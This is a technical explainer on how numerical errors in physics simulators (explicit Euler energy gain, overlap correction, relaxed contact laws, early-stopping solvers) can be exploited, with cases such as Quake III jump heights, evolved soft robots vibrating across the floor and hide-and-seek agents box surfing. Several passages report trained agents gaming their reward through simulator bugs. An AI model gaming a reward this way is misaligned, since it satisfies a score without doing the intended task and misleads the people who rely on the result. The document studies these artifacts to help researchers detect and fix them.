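The control step limits how quickly a policy can reverse its actions. Suppose a limb starts at rest under explicit Euler and its motor pushes with constant force for n timesteps. A fraction 1/n of the kinetic energy the limb gains is free, meaning that it doesn't come from the motor's work. If the policy can reverse the push at every timestep, a push can last just one timestep, and all the energy it adds is free because the limb gains speed before it moves. Holding each action for four timesteps reduces the free share to a quarter, and holding it for ten reduces it to a tenth. Under semi-implicit Euler the error has the opposite sign, so the motor does more work than the limb gains in kinetic energy.

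A longer control step can also add energy. Some environments calculate a spring-like torque once and hold it for the whole control step T, while the joint keeps moving. Even if the simulator solved the motion between decisions perfectly, the joint's energy would grow on average by a factor of 1 + ½T²ω² per decision. At T = 0.02 seconds and ω = 10, the energy grows by a factor of about 2.7 in a second unless damping removes it. The simulated motor does this work, so the energy is not strictly spurious. A real robot that held its torques for equally long would behave the same way, and a smaller simulation timestep would not change the result. If the real motor updates its torque more often, the difference is a modelling error.

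Damping should remove energy, but an explicit damper can add it if the timestep h is too long. At each step, the damper multiplies a body's velocity by 1 − hd, where d is the damping coefficient divided by the mass. If hd is between 1 and 2, the body reverses direction at each step but still slows down. If hd is above 2, the body speeds up. At 2.5, for example, the factor is −1.5, so the kinetic energy more than doubles at each step. For the same damping coefficient, lighter parts cross this threshold at shorter timesteps. Treating the damper implicitly divides the velocity by 1 + hd instead, which can never add energy. MuJoCo does this for joint damping by default.

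Stiff motor gains are a related risk. The DART primer warns that many gains that are stable at a timestep of 1/1,000 of a second are unstable at 1/60. For a simple joint under semi-implicit Euler, hω must stay below 2, so ω must be below 2,000 at the shorter timestep but below 120 at the longer one. Because stiffness rises with the square of ω, the maximum stable stiffness is about 278 times lower at the longer timestep.

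Simulated motors often include a filter that delays their response. MuJoCo's *Computation* says that such a filter diverges under Euler integration if its time constant is shorter than the timestep. But by the formula given there, the filter starts to overshoot at that point and diverges only when the time constant is below half the timestep. MuJoCo also offers an exact version of the filter that is stable at any setting.

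A badly specified damper can also add energy. MuJoCo lets users define damping as a polynomial in speed, and does not check that the force always opposes motion. With a resisting force of v − 3v|v| + v³, for example, the joint resists slow and fast movement but is pushed in its direction of motion between about 0.4 and 2.6 radians per second. A policy could learn to stay in that range. A smaller timestep would not remove the push, so this is a modelling error.

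### Frame rates and jump height in Quake III

In many computer games, the timestep was the time between two displayed frames, which players could change in the settings. Players of *Quake III Arena*, released in 1999, found that certain frame rates let them jump higher. The most detailed explanation comes from a player called Coriolis, who wrote a modification to measure jumps and published the results in August 2000. Survivor later reposted the text in *The DEFINITIVE fps physics post cloned*.

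A jump starts at 270 units per second and gravity is 800 units per second squared, so the player should rise 270²/(2 × 800) = 45.6 units. But the game rounds the velocity to a whole number after every frame. At 125 frames per second, a frame lasts 8 milliseconds and gravity should reduce the upward velocity by 6.4. The velocity drops from 270 to 263.6, which rounds to 264, so the player loses only 6 in this frame and in each one after it. Effective gravity is therefore 6 × 125 = 750, and the jump reaches about 49 units. At 333 frames per second, gravity should remove 2.4 per frame but removes only 2, which lowers effective gravity to 667 and raises the jump to about 55 units, a fifth higher than it should be.

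Coriolis described the rounding correctly but probably got its direction wrong. He concluded that the best frame rates leave a remainder just above one half when 800 is divided by the frame rate. Since the game rounds the velocity to the nearest whole number, a remainder just below one half is what helps the player. A reply in the same thread supports this. The poster failed a jump at 170 frames per second, one of the rates Coriolis recommended, but made it at 125 and seemed to jump higher still at 333. The engine counts time in whole milliseconds, so a setting of 170 gives 5-millisecond frames. Gravity then takes exactly 4 off the velocity each frame, so there is nothing to round.

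Players had found good frame rates by trial, without knowing why they worked, and the correction fits these too. ETJump, a modification of a later game on the same engine, lists 43, 76 and 125 frames per second as the traditional choices. In whole milliseconds, these frames last 23, 13 and 8. Gravity should therefore remove 18.4, 10.4 and 6.4 units of speed per frame, and the remainder is 0.4 in each case.

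Unlike the Euler errors above, the gain from this artifact grows when the frame is shortened from 8 to 3 milliseconds, because the game rounds more often. A refinement test that changed only the timestep would therefore be misleading. The usual fix is a fixed timestep. OpenArena Wiki's *Game physics* explains that calling the movement code at the same interval for everyone gives all players the same rounding error. This makes the game fair but does not remove the error. In ETJump the interval is 8 milliseconds, and players generally regard turning off the fixed timestep to jump higher at 333 frames per second as cheating.

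The original *Quake* had a similar fault in water. Speed Demos Archive's *FPS = Fastest Possible Swimspeed?* reports top swimming speeds of around 180 at 10 frames per second, 190 at 20 and 200 at 30, and up to 220 on faster machines. It does not explain the cause, so these speeds are weaker evidence than the jump.

Players also exploit errors that have little to do with the frame rate. In *What is Strafe Jumping?*, Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin describe a technique that avoids the intended friction and lets a player move up to twice as fast. The technique comes from the game's movement rule, so a finer timestep would probably not remove it.

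### How much of this happens in modern reinforcement learning?

Sims's is the only documented case here of a search exploiting an integrator's energy error, and it comes from work on evolutionary algorithms more than thirty years ago. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a later re-implementation of his creatures, also reports deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines. The Quake jump has a clearer mechanism and is better quantified, but it was found by people rather than by a search algorithm. Bao and colleagues list the integrator and step size among the influences on energy conservation in simulated walking robots, but give no example of a policy that gained reward from them.

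One likely reason is that robotics simulators have moved away from explicit Euler. The wheeled Go2's leg motors have a stiffness of about 47 newton-metres per radian. If a leg's inertia is around 0.05 kilogram square metres (an assumed figure), its natural frequency is about 31 radians per second. Semi-implicit Euler would stay stable up to a timestep of 65 milliseconds, well above the 5 milliseconds used in training. Torque penalties also discourage violent twitching.

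The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such exploits are absent, since researchers tend to fix these bugs without publishing them, as Lehman and colleagues point out. A good place to look would be a robot with low-mass, lightly damped links that can spin freely, trained under MuJoCo's default integrator, because the pendulum example shows that energy can still grow with that integrator.

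## How does overlap between bodies become a source of motion?

Integrator errors add energy gradually as a body moves. An overlap can add much more in a single timestep, because the simulator has to push the bodies apart and may push too hard.

### Passing through a wall between two tests

A simulator that tests for collisions once per timestep can miss one. At 10 metres per second and h = 0.01 seconds, a body moves 10 centimetres per timestep. Suppose a very small body flies at a wall 5 centimetres thick. In about half of all approaches, it is in front of the wall at one test and behind it at the next, so it passes through at full speed. This is usually called *tunnelling*.

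A test that detects the body inside the wall may not stop it either. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that simulators measure an overlap along the shortest vector that would separate the two shapes. Once a small body is past the middle of the wall, this vector points out of the far side, in the direction the body is already moving. Another quarter of the approaches get through this way, so the wall stops only one in four.

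A body overlaps the wall while it travels a distance equal to the wall's thickness plus its own length, so a collision test is certain to detect it if it moves less than that per timestep. Tunnelling is therefore mostly a risk with small, fast objects and thin obstacles, and it would be most useful to an agent in a task where the goal lies behind a barrier. If the simulator treats everything below a certain height as solid ground, a foot cannot come out on the other side. It sinks deeper instead, and the correction grows with the depth.

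### How simulators push bodies apart

The separating velocity that many engines add to a contact is called the *Baumgarte correction*. Le Lidec and colleagues give it as the depth of the overlap times a coefficient proportional to 1/h. If d is the depth and β is the share of it that the engine tries to remove in one timestep, the velocity is

v = βd/h

To remove a 5-millimetre overlap in one timestep of 0.01 seconds, an engine must move the body upwards at 0.5 metres per second. If that velocity persists after the overlap is gone, the contact cannot hold the body back, because it can only push, and the body rises by a further v²/2g, or about 12.7 millimetres. An engine that caps the correction speed at 0.1 metres per second needs five timesteps to clear the same overlap, and the body then rises by at most about 0.5 millimetres.

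Removing a smaller share of the overlap per timestep also helps. With β = 0.2, the correction starts at 0.1 metres per second and shrinks with the overlap. Gravity slows the body faster than the correction shrinks, so the solver continues to set its speed and the body reaches the surface without a hop.

But that result depends on the timestep. At h = 0.002 seconds, the same β immediately gives the body a speed of 0.5 metres per second. Gravity removes only 0.02 metres per second in each timestep, so the body keeps most of its speed and rises about 8 millimetres above the ground. Shortening the timestep in a refinement test can therefore strengthen this artifact, unless the researcher also reduces β to keep β/h constant.

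A body that simply falls gains little from the correction. If it lands at speed u, it sinks by at most uh before a test detects the overlap, so the correction sends it back at no more than βu. A landing that should end in a stop may turn into a small bounce, but the bounce only returns energy the body already had. The body makes a net gain only if it enters the overlap more slowly than the correction pushes it out.

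*Position projection* moves the bodies apart directly, without changing their velocities. Lifting a body by 5 millimetres still adds about 0.05 joules of potential energy per kilogram, and the move may push the body into a neighbour. But some engines calculate velocity from the change in position, so moving 5 millimetres in 0.01 seconds gives the body a velocity of 0.5 metres per second, the same as a full Baumgarte correction.

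Spring-like contact pushes a body harder the deeper it sinks. In exact physics, a spring without damping returns all the energy it absorbs. A simulator checks for contact only at intervals, so a body can sink some distance before the first check detects it, avoiding part of the resistance on the way in. It may also miss part of the push on the way out, so whether it gains or loses energy overall depends on when the checks occur.

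For example, a simulated 1-kilogram body can gain energy by hitting an undamped contact spring at 2 metres per second, without gravity. The simulator uses semi-implicit Euler with a timestep of 0.005 seconds. If the spring's stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, the body's energy after the bounce is within 5% of its original energy. At 100,000 newtons per metre, the body leaves at between 1.3 and 3 metres per second, depending on when it lands, and at 3 it has 2.25 times its original energy. The average energy gain over all possible landing times is 23%, but a policy that learned to time its landings could gain much more. Engines normally damp their contacts, which removes some or all of this extra energy.

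A simulator can register an overlap that took little or no energy to create. A foot under a heavy load can sink slowly into the ground if the contact solver stops early. A limb can swell or swing into another part of the same body. A false contact, like the ones that threw cans out of baskets in PhysX, takes no energy because the bodies don't actually overlap. Some designers penalise overlap in the reward, as in IndustReal, a system for training assembly robots.

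### Soft robots that vibrated across the ground

The best-explained exploit of this kind comes from *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013), which evolved soft robots made of small cubes, or cells, usually in a 10×10×10 grid. Muscle cells swelled and shrank by 20% in a fixed rhythm, while passive cells were either soft or hard. The robots had no controller, so their shape and materials determined how they moved. Each run evolved a population of 30 robots for 1,000 generations and scored each robot by how far its centre of mass travelled in ten muscle cycles.

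They used VoxCAD, a simulator that Hiller and Lipson describe in detail in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (2012). It treats each cell as a mass and connects it to its neighbours with elastic beams. The floor is as stiff as whichever cell is touching it. Hiller and Lipson chose this because a stiffer floor would need a shorter timestep, and they accepted the resulting "significant floor penetration in some cases".

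Lehman and colleagues describe a simulator that saved computation by estimating how short a timestep each robot needed. It rated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them a shorter timestep. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells, which ran with a long timestep. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between timesteps, before the simulator detected the collision, and the simulator then pushed them back up with a large force. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

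Friction probably turned the upward pushes into forward motion. In VoxCAD, a resting cell stays in place until the sideways force on it exceeds a limit proportional to the force pressing it down. A cell that has just been thrown upwards is not pressed against the ground, so the rest of the body can pull it forward until it lands and friction holds it again. Repeated many times a second, this would move the robot forward like a ratchet. This explanation is an inference from the friction rule, because the anecdote does not describe the forward motion in this much detail.

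The researchers made three repairs:

- They increased the damping of cells in contact with the ground, which removed energy from the rebound.
- They raised the minimum size of a robot, so evolution could no longer reach the longest timesteps.
- They changed the timestep calculation to reduce penetration of the ground.

Lehman and colleagues do not report whether any one of these fixes would have been enough. Changing the timestep calculation addresses the cause most directly. A larger minimum size prevents only the exploit that evolution had already found, and extra damping also affects robots that walk properly.

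One detail does not fit the published simulator. Hiller and Lipson set the timestep from the stiffest connection in the body, relative to the lighter of the two cells it joins:

h < 1/(2πω), where ω = √(k/m)

This rule does not depend on the number of cells, so a tiny robot made of the same materials as a large one would get the same timestep, although a robot without any hard cells would get a longer one. The rule is also cautious. It keeps hω below about 0.16, where a bounce on an undamped floor spring of the same stiffness would gain less than 1% in energy. The simulator in which the exploit evolved therefore probably chose its timestep another way, or the anecdote simplifies what happened.

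*Unshackling Evolution* does not mention the vibrating robots, so the evidence for them is a first-hand account that gives no speeds, timesteps or number of robots. In one of the paper's experiments, Cheney and colleagues reduced each robot's score in proportion to the share of the grid it filled. A robot with 10 of the 1,000 possible cells would have kept 99% of its score, so a penalty like this would have favoured the exploit. They also describe a gait called Jitter, which appeared only under penalties of this kind. But Jitter robots had long bodies and bounced a large rear section, so the gait was probably ordinary movement.

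The exploit was possible because evolution could change the body, and the body determined the timestep. A policy for a fixed robot usually can't affect the timestep. It might in an engine that adapts its timestep during a simulation, but engines that measure their error, like Kurtz and Castro's integrator, shorten the step when the error grows. VoxCAD instead used a heuristic to predict which bodies would be unstable, and the prediction was wrong for very small ones.

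### Jumping from colliding corners and walking up walls

Karl Sims had met a similar problem two decades earlier, when he evolved his block creatures to jump. Lehman and colleagues report that a bug in his code for detecting and responding to collisions threw a creature into the air, like an impossibly strong grasshopper, if it brought the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way. Sims fixed the bug, and later creatures found other ways to move.

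The anecdote contains no description of the error. Corners are a likely place for one, because a slight movement of a corner can abruptly change the direction of the shortest way out of an overlap. Two parts of the same body should push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which cannot lift the creature as a whole. The faulty response therefore either broke this balance or drove one of the parts hard against the ground.

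The scoring made the bug especially valuable because one of Sims's measures for jumping was the greatest height that the creature's lowest part reached, so one successful collision was enough for a high score. Cheney's robots were scored on distance, and each correction moved them only a little, so they needed an artifact they could trigger repeatedly. Rare errors are therefore more likely to matter when the reward is based on a maximum than when it is based on an average.

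In the video game NERO, players train teams of robots that evolve while the game runs, and can place walls around the robots to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them up and over the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. The NERO team had to work around the bug before the robots learned to walk around walls.

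One plausible explanation is that each wiggle pushed the robot slightly into the wall, and the engine corrected the overlap by moving it partly upwards. But the anecdote doesn't describe the bug or how it was fixed, and an error in the engine's movement rules could produce the same behavior. Agents in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation, also gained from contact with walls, because the simulator's movement rule let them slide along the surface.

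### Contact physics and permissive rules in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were hidden and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

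The best-known exploit is box surfing. After about 380 million episodes, seekers learned to bring a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked, climb onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, which they could do even when they were not touching the ground. If an agent held the box it was standing on, the box moved too. Box surfing relies on this permissive game rule, which solving the physics more accurately would not change.

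According to a Packt Hub news article on the project, hiders occasionally took a box and kept running if nothing penalised them for leaving the play area. Baker and colleagues added a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

Two other behaviours seem to involve the physics. According to Packt Hub, hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

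| Behaviour | What made it possible | Expected effect of more accurate physics |
|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | Agents could push themselves along without touching the ground | None |
| Running away with a box | No penalty for leaving the play area | None |
| Removing ramps | Contact physics, details not reported | Probably weaker |
| Launching off a wall | A ramp pressed against a wall, details not reported | Probably weaker |

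Overlap is a likely cause of the launches. An agent that forces a ramp into a wall creates an overlap that the solver must correct, and the ramp's slope could direct some of that correction upwards. No one has published a test of this explanation. In their discussion, Baker and colleagues list agents "exploiting inaccuracies of the physics simulations" separately from surfing, but give no examples or measurements. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, also writes that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. Both accounts show that the researchers saw such behaviour, but not how much reward it earned or whether it would persist with a smaller timestep.

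Box surfing is better documented, and it appeared in training despite a lot of randomisation. With random walls, the agents went through all six stages of strategy, including surfing. Without walls, they reached at most four, and with the most fixed layout only two. Surfing worked in almost any layout, and training in varied layouts helped the agents reach it. Variety might also help agents find a contact error that works in as many layouts.

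Competition also limited how useful surfing was. Hiders learned to lock the boxes before building their shelter, and teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider. A robot training alone has no opponent to block an exploit, so the designer has to notice it.

### Flying robots and a block that shot away

Practitioners often report robots that take off, but rarely establish why. On the forum of PyBullet, a Python interface to the Bullet physics engine, tingxfan, in *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, described a simulated humanoid that learned to fly. Its training was curiosity-driven, meaning that it rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar or unpredictable situations. The physics error itself may therefore have earned reward, since a sudden launch is hard to predict.

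Two other users replied with similar problems. One was training a four-legged robot to jump, and it learned to fly instead, apparently by using its motors to overcome gravity. The other user's robot shot into the air when it began to fall over, but this user did not mention any learning. Only two of the three reports describe a trained policy, and neither includes the reward or the simulator settings.

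Erwin Coumans, Bullet's creator, suggested several possible causes, including joints hitting their limits, excessive forces or torques, and too large a timestep. He recommended smaller torques and a smaller timestep. Nobody in the thread reported trying either, so it is unknown whether the robots flew because of overlap, joint limits, the integrator or something else. A joint limit could produce much the same sudden motion as an overlap, because an engine may also add velocity to correct a joint that has gone past its limit.

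*Debugging a new RL manipulation environment* (Frizza, 2026) describes training a simulated robot arm in MuJoCo to pick up a cube. Some training runs crashed because the simulation produced infinite or undefined numbers. MuJoCo can save the last 100 timesteps before such a crash, and the first recordings showed the arm intersecting itself. Frizza then ended any episode in which this happened. Crashes became rarer, and later recordings showed the gripper squeezing the cube against the robot's base until the cube shot out at high speed.

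Frizza had made the gripper's contacts very stiff in earlier experiments because its fingers sank too far into objects. The stiff contacts reduced the overlap but produced explosive forces, much as the stiffer spring did in the example above. He improved the contacts by replacing the gripper's detailed mesh with a simple box and changing MuJoCo's friction settings so that objects slipped less. He could then return the stiffness to its default value, and the crashes became rare.

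The flying block was an artifact, but there is no evidence that the policy exploited it. Frizza rewarded the policy for lifting the cube, which it could not yet do, and a crash ended training instead of raising the return. He said that ending episodes on self-intersection kept the policy from learning to intersect itself, but he did not measure whether self-intersection had earned it any reward. He also changed several settings, so his account cannot show how much each one contributed.

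## What can an agent gain from approximate contact forces?

An agent can also gain from contact errors even when bodies barely overlap. Most simulators solve a simplified contact problem, and many stop before the solution converges, so the support and friction forces can be wrong at any footstep. These errors could help a policy if friction is too weak when a foot drags or too strong when it pushes off, or if sliding pushes the body upward.

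### The laws of contact

Take a single contact, such as a foot on the floor, with a gap φ between them at the start of a timestep. The solver must find the pressing force f_n and the friction force f_t. It must also find two velocities for the end of the timestep: v_n, at which the gap opens, and v_t, at which the foot slides. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, state the laws that these quantities must obey:

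- No penetration and no pulling: φ/h + v_n ≥ 0 and f_n ≥ 0, and at least one of the two is zero. The floor pushes only if the foot ends the timestep exactly on the surface.
- Coulomb's friction cone: |f_t| ≤ μf_n, where μ is the friction coefficient. A foot that presses with 30 newtons at μ = 0.5 gets at most 15 newtons of friction. The permitted forces form a cone when drawn in three dimensions.
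- Maximum dissipation: if the foot slides, friction has its full size μf_n and points directly against the sliding. This removes energy as fast as the cone allows.

A *complementarity condition* requires at least one of two non-negative quantities to be zero. This family of contact models is named after it.

### Why simulators rarely solve the laws exactly

Each contact can separate, stick or slide. A robot with four box-shaped feet may touch the floor at 16 corners, which gives about 43 million combinations of these states. The contacts also affect each other, and the load on each foot sets its friction limit.

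Beker and colleagues show that the problem would be easy if the sliding directions and friction limits were known in advance. It would then be *convex*, meaning that any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall. Without that knowledge, the problem is not convex, and they report that no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

Even the exact contact laws don't always determine a single set of forces. When a box rests on four corners, its weight can be shared among them in many ways without changing its motion, and the solver's result can depend on its starting guess or the order in which it handles the contacts. Le Lidec and colleagues found that solvers which handle one contact at a time produced opposing sideways forces at the corners of a resting cube. These didn't affect the cube's motion, but forces like these would change a reward that penalises large foot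 forces. A policy might lower such a penalty by reaching the same pose in a different way, although nobody seems to have reported this.

The table shows how common engines simplify the laws. It follows Beker and colleagues, except that the artifact for RaiSim comes from Le Lidec and colleagues. The matches are approximate because every engine customises its solver.

| Simplification | Engines | Main artifact |
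|---|---|---|
| Pyramid instead of a cone | PhysX, ODE, DART | Friction depends on direction |
| Convex relaxation | Chrono | Sliding bodies lift off |
| Convex relaxation with compliance | MuJoCo, Drake | Lift-off, sinking and creep |
| Modified sliding rule | RaiSim | Sliding removes too little energy |
| None | Kamino, Dojo, Simple | None from the contact law |

Beker and colleagues call the relaxation with compliance the default choice for reinforcement learning, because it always has exactly one solution and a good solver finds it in a few iterations. They recommend the exact laws for grasping and in-hand manipulation.

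### Friction that depends on direction

Replacing the round friction cone with a four-sided pyramid makes the equations linear except for the complementarity conditions, which suits older and better-studied solvers. In the version Le Lidec and colleagues describe, friction along each of two axes can reach μf_n independently, so friction along the diagonal can reach √2 · μf_n, 41% more than the round cone allows.

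Maximum dissipation makes this worse by pushing the friction force towards the corners of the pyramid. If a block slides at 20 degrees to one axis, friction acts at 45 degrees to that axis instead of directly against the motion. It slows the block 28% too strongly and also pushes it sideways with about 60% of the correct friction force. Le Lidec and colleagues saw this kind of error when a cube they slid across a plane drifted off its straight path.

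A policy could exploit the pyramid by turning its body so that its feet push along a diagonal, where they have more grip. This would work best if the pyramid's axes stayed fixed relative to the floor. An engine that realigns them with the direction of sliding would remove much of the advantage.

Adding sides to the pyramid would reveal the exploit, but a smaller timestep or more solver iterations wouldn't, because the error comes from the pyramid's shape. The largest excess falls to about 8% with eight sides and 2% with sixteen, though each extra side adds computation.

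### Sliding that turns into height

The convex relaxation keeps the round cone but changes the rule for a sliding contact. Under the exact laws, a foot that slides under load ends the timestep on the floor, so φ/h + v_n = 0. Under the relaxed law,

φ/h + v_n = μ|v_t|

The foot must therefore move away from the floor as it slides. Once it slides steadily and v_n returns to zero, it hovers at a gap of φ = hμ|v_t|. At 1 metre per second, with μ = 0.5 and h = 0.005 seconds, the gap is 2.5 millimetres. *Complementarity-Free Multi-Contact Modeling and Optimization for Dexterous Manipulation* (Jin, 2024) describes the same gap, which grows with the timestep and the sliding speed.

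The gap should vanish under this formula as the timestep shrinks, but Kurtz and Castro found that the gliding in MuJoCo persists. This is probably because MuJoCo replaces the term φ/h with a spring-and-damper rule. The gap then depends on the stiffness and damping settings, which need not change with the timestep.

The relaxed law can also make a body hop. Suppose a block touching the floor suddenly starts sliding at 1 metre per second, with the same μ and h. Under the exact laws, it would lose about 0.025 metres per second to friction and stay on the floor. Under the relaxed law, a single block takes the permitted velocity closest to the one it would have without contact. Its new velocity is 0.78 metres per second forwards and 0.39 upwards, so it rises almost 8 millimetres.

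The block loses about a quarter of its kinetic energy in the hop, so the hop creates no spurious energy. However, it lifts the block without any leg pushing, and a smaller timestep barely changes the hop. A policy rewarded for jumping could use this if it could start a fast slide while the foot was already touching the floor. It would gain much less by landing with the foot already moving sideways, at least in an engine that applies contact forces before bodies touch, because the relaxed law would then stop the foot slightly above the floor.

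Le Lidec and colleagues observed similar behaviour in a cube that started on a plane with a sideways velocity. Under the relaxed law, the cube began to bounce, and its energy differed clearly from the value they calculated by hand. Its energy under the exact laws closely matched that value.

RaiSim's rule stops the lift-off by forcing a sliding contact to stay on the surface. However, its friction no longer points directly against the motion, and the cube lost less energy than it should have. When the researchers dragged a cube with a steadily growing force, it slid faster under RaiSim's rule than under the exact laws. This error could benefit a policy rewarded for pushing an object a long way with little effort.

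### Grips that slowly give way

Added compliance lets loaded contacts sink, and it also removes static friction, the force that holds a motionless object in place. In an example from Beker and colleagues, a pen held between two fingers slides down no matter how hard the fingers squeeze.

The reason is that friction in this model depends on velocity. A contact with compliance R and damping b produces a friction force of b|v_t|/R, up to the limit of the cone. For a block held against a wall by a single contact, this force must equal the weight mg, so the block creeps downwards at Rmg/b. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that MuJoCo sets R to a small fraction α of a quantity that equals 1/m for this block. The creep speed is then

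|v_t| = αg/b

With illustrative values of α = 0.05 and b = 100 per second, the block moves at about 5 millimetres per second, or 5 centimetres over a 10-second episode. The pressing force does not appear in the formula, so pressing harder does not change the block's speed.

Creep mostly hinders a policy that has to hold something still, but it would help a simulated hand that earns reward for shifting a tool through its fingers, because the tool would move without the hand loosening its grip. Le Lidec and colleagues regard MuJoCo's compliance as a numerical aid with no physical purpose, and they consider Drake's way of choosing R more physical.

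### What happens when the solver stops early

Many engines use *projected Gauss-Seidel*, including PhysX, Bullet, ODE and DART, according to Beker and colleagues. The method adjusts each contact force in turn while holding the others fixed, then repeats the sweep. It is popular because each sweep takes little computation and the forces stay inside the friction cone (or pyramid) whenever it stops. An unfinished solution is therefore hard to notice, since every force in it is permitted.

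The error can be large when a heavy body rests on a light one. Suppose a block of mass M sits on a block of mass m, which sits on the floor. The solver starts with all forces at zero and visits the floor contact first:

1. At the floor, it finds the force that holds up the light block plus whatever load the upper contact has passed down so far. In the first sweep this is only the light block's own weight.
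2. At the upper contact, it finds the force that makes the two blocks move together. This passes a little more of the heavy block's weight down, ready for the next sweep.

Each sweep therefore adds at most one light block's weight to the force at the floor. After k sweeps, the missing share of the total weight is

(M/(M + m))^k

| Mass ratio M/m | Weight missing after 10 sweeps | Sweeps needed to get within 1% |
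|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 10 | 39% | 49 |
| 100 | 91% | 463 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | about 4.6 million |

The friction limit at the floor has the same percentage error, because it is μ times the pressing force. At a mass ratio of 10, the limit in that timestep is only 61% of what it should be.

Engines reduce this error by starting each solve from the previous timestep's forces, which is called *warm-starting*. The error then appears mainly when the load changes. For example, suppose the blocks have a mass ratio of 100 and suddenly come to rest on the floor, with ten sweeps per timestep, h = 0.005 seconds and no correction of overlap. The floor's force is too small for the first four timesteps, then overshoots, reaching about 1.6 times the true weight in the tenth timestep. The stack sinks 3.8 millimetres into the floor, then partly rebounds and settles at a depth of 2.3 millimetres.

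A policy that suddenly shifts a heavy load could use this delay by dragging the light body while friction is too weak and pushing off against it while friction is too strong. The delay lasts a few timesteps, and a typical policy makes a decision every four timesteps, so the policy could plausibly learn the timing. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it applies to light bodies squeezed between heavy ones, such as a small object that a robot arm presses onto a table.

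More sweeps would remove the error, as would a solver that updates all the contacts together, such as Newton's method, which MuJoCo uses by default. Each Newton iteration takes more computation, but the method needs far fewer iterations and works well with large mass ratios.

### Comparing contact solvers

*Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX on the same models. The researchers found that each engine did best on the kind of system it was designed for. MuJoCo performed best on the robotics tests, and the game engines performed best on the gaming tests, with no clear leader among them. The three researchers had created MuJoCo, so they were comparing their own engine with its rivals. They tested complete engines, so it is hard to say how much of any difference came from the contact solver.

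Le Lidec and colleagues avoided that problem by reimplementing the main contact models and solvers in a single framework, with the same collision detection and equations of motion. Unless a test required otherwise, they used a timestep of 1 millisecond and ran each solver until its error fell below 10⁻⁶ or it reached 10,000 iterations. With such a short timestep and high iteration limit, the remaining errors come mostly from the contact models themselves or from solvers that failed to converge.

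One test placed a 1,000-kilogram cube on a 1-gram cube, a mass ratio of one million. All the solvers that treat one contact at a time reached the iteration limit and produced unrealistic motion. This is consistent with the formula above, which implies that 99% of the weight would still be missing after 10,000 sweeps. The methods that treat all contacts together performed well. The one-at-a-time solvers also became accurate as the masses became more similar.

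In another test, the researchers dragged a 1-kilogram cube with a force that rose from 0 to 20 newtons over one second. They compared each run with a reference run that used a much smaller timestep. Under the convex relaxation, the error in the cube's path grew in proportion to the timestep. Under the exact laws or RaiSim's rule, the energy barely changed with the timestep.

The paper also simulates Solo-12, a small quadruped with twelve joints, under model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans the next short stretch of motion. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the feet mostly stuck and the choice of contact model hardly affected the robot's speed. On bumpy ground with a roughness of 10 centimetres and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the feet often slipped. There, the robot's speed under the relaxed law and under RaiSim's rule differed significantly from its speed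 under the exact laws, although the paper shows this only in plots. Even the solver for the exact laws sometimes reached its limit of 10,000 iterations on this ground. A training simulator that stops after a few iterations would presumably fail to converge more often.

This is strong evidence that approximate contact forces can change how a robot walks. It doesn't show that a learning algorithm would exploit them, because the controller planned its steps and wasn't trained in any of the simulators. A learned policy might walk faster in one simulator because it exploits an error there, or because the error happens to suit its gait.

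The accuracy of simulated object manipulation also depends heavily on the physics engine. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by Collins and colleagues in which Newton reproduced objects' poses with about a third as much error as Bullet 2.78. Both engines ran inside the same simulation platform, V-REP.

### When contact handling decides whether training works

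The closest evidence from reinforcement learning concerns the number of contacts a simulator creates. In *Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robot Assembly*, Vuong and Pham (2023) trained a robot arm in MuJoCo to insert pins into tight holes. MuJoCo cannot represent a hole as a single convex shape, so they built a round hole from 100 convex pieces. A pin can touch several pieces at once, and each contact acts like a separate spring, so ten contacts pointing the same way make the surface ten times as stiff, although the real material is the same.

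To show the effect, they simulated a box on a slope made of many small pieces, with up to 512 contacts. The simulated box got stuck, while a real box slid to the bottom, as theory predicts. They attribute the sticking to contact forces that grew too large and caused too much friction. In such a simulator, a policy might gain grip by turning an object so that it touches more pieces.

Their remedy merges similar contacts into a chosen number of clusters, then scales down the clusters' stiffness so that the total stays within a limit. In the training experiments, the limit was twice the stiffness of a single contact.

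Without stiffness scaling, policies trained with the round pin learned more slowly as the number of clusters rose from 2 to 10, and with 6 or more they never reached a 100% success rate. Vuong and Pham suggest that the simulation became unstable and made the force readings chaotic. In a separate test, a simple force controller also became unstable at six contacts. With scaled stiffness, training with 10 clusters reached a 100% success rate.

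They then tested three policies that had reached 100% in simulation on a real double-pin task, with a clearance of 0.2 millimetres and 20 attempts each:

| Contact handling in training | Success on the real robot | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 clusters | 0% | – |
| 4 clusters | 100% | 3.63 seconds |
| 10 clusters, scaled stiffness | 95% | 2.87 seconds |

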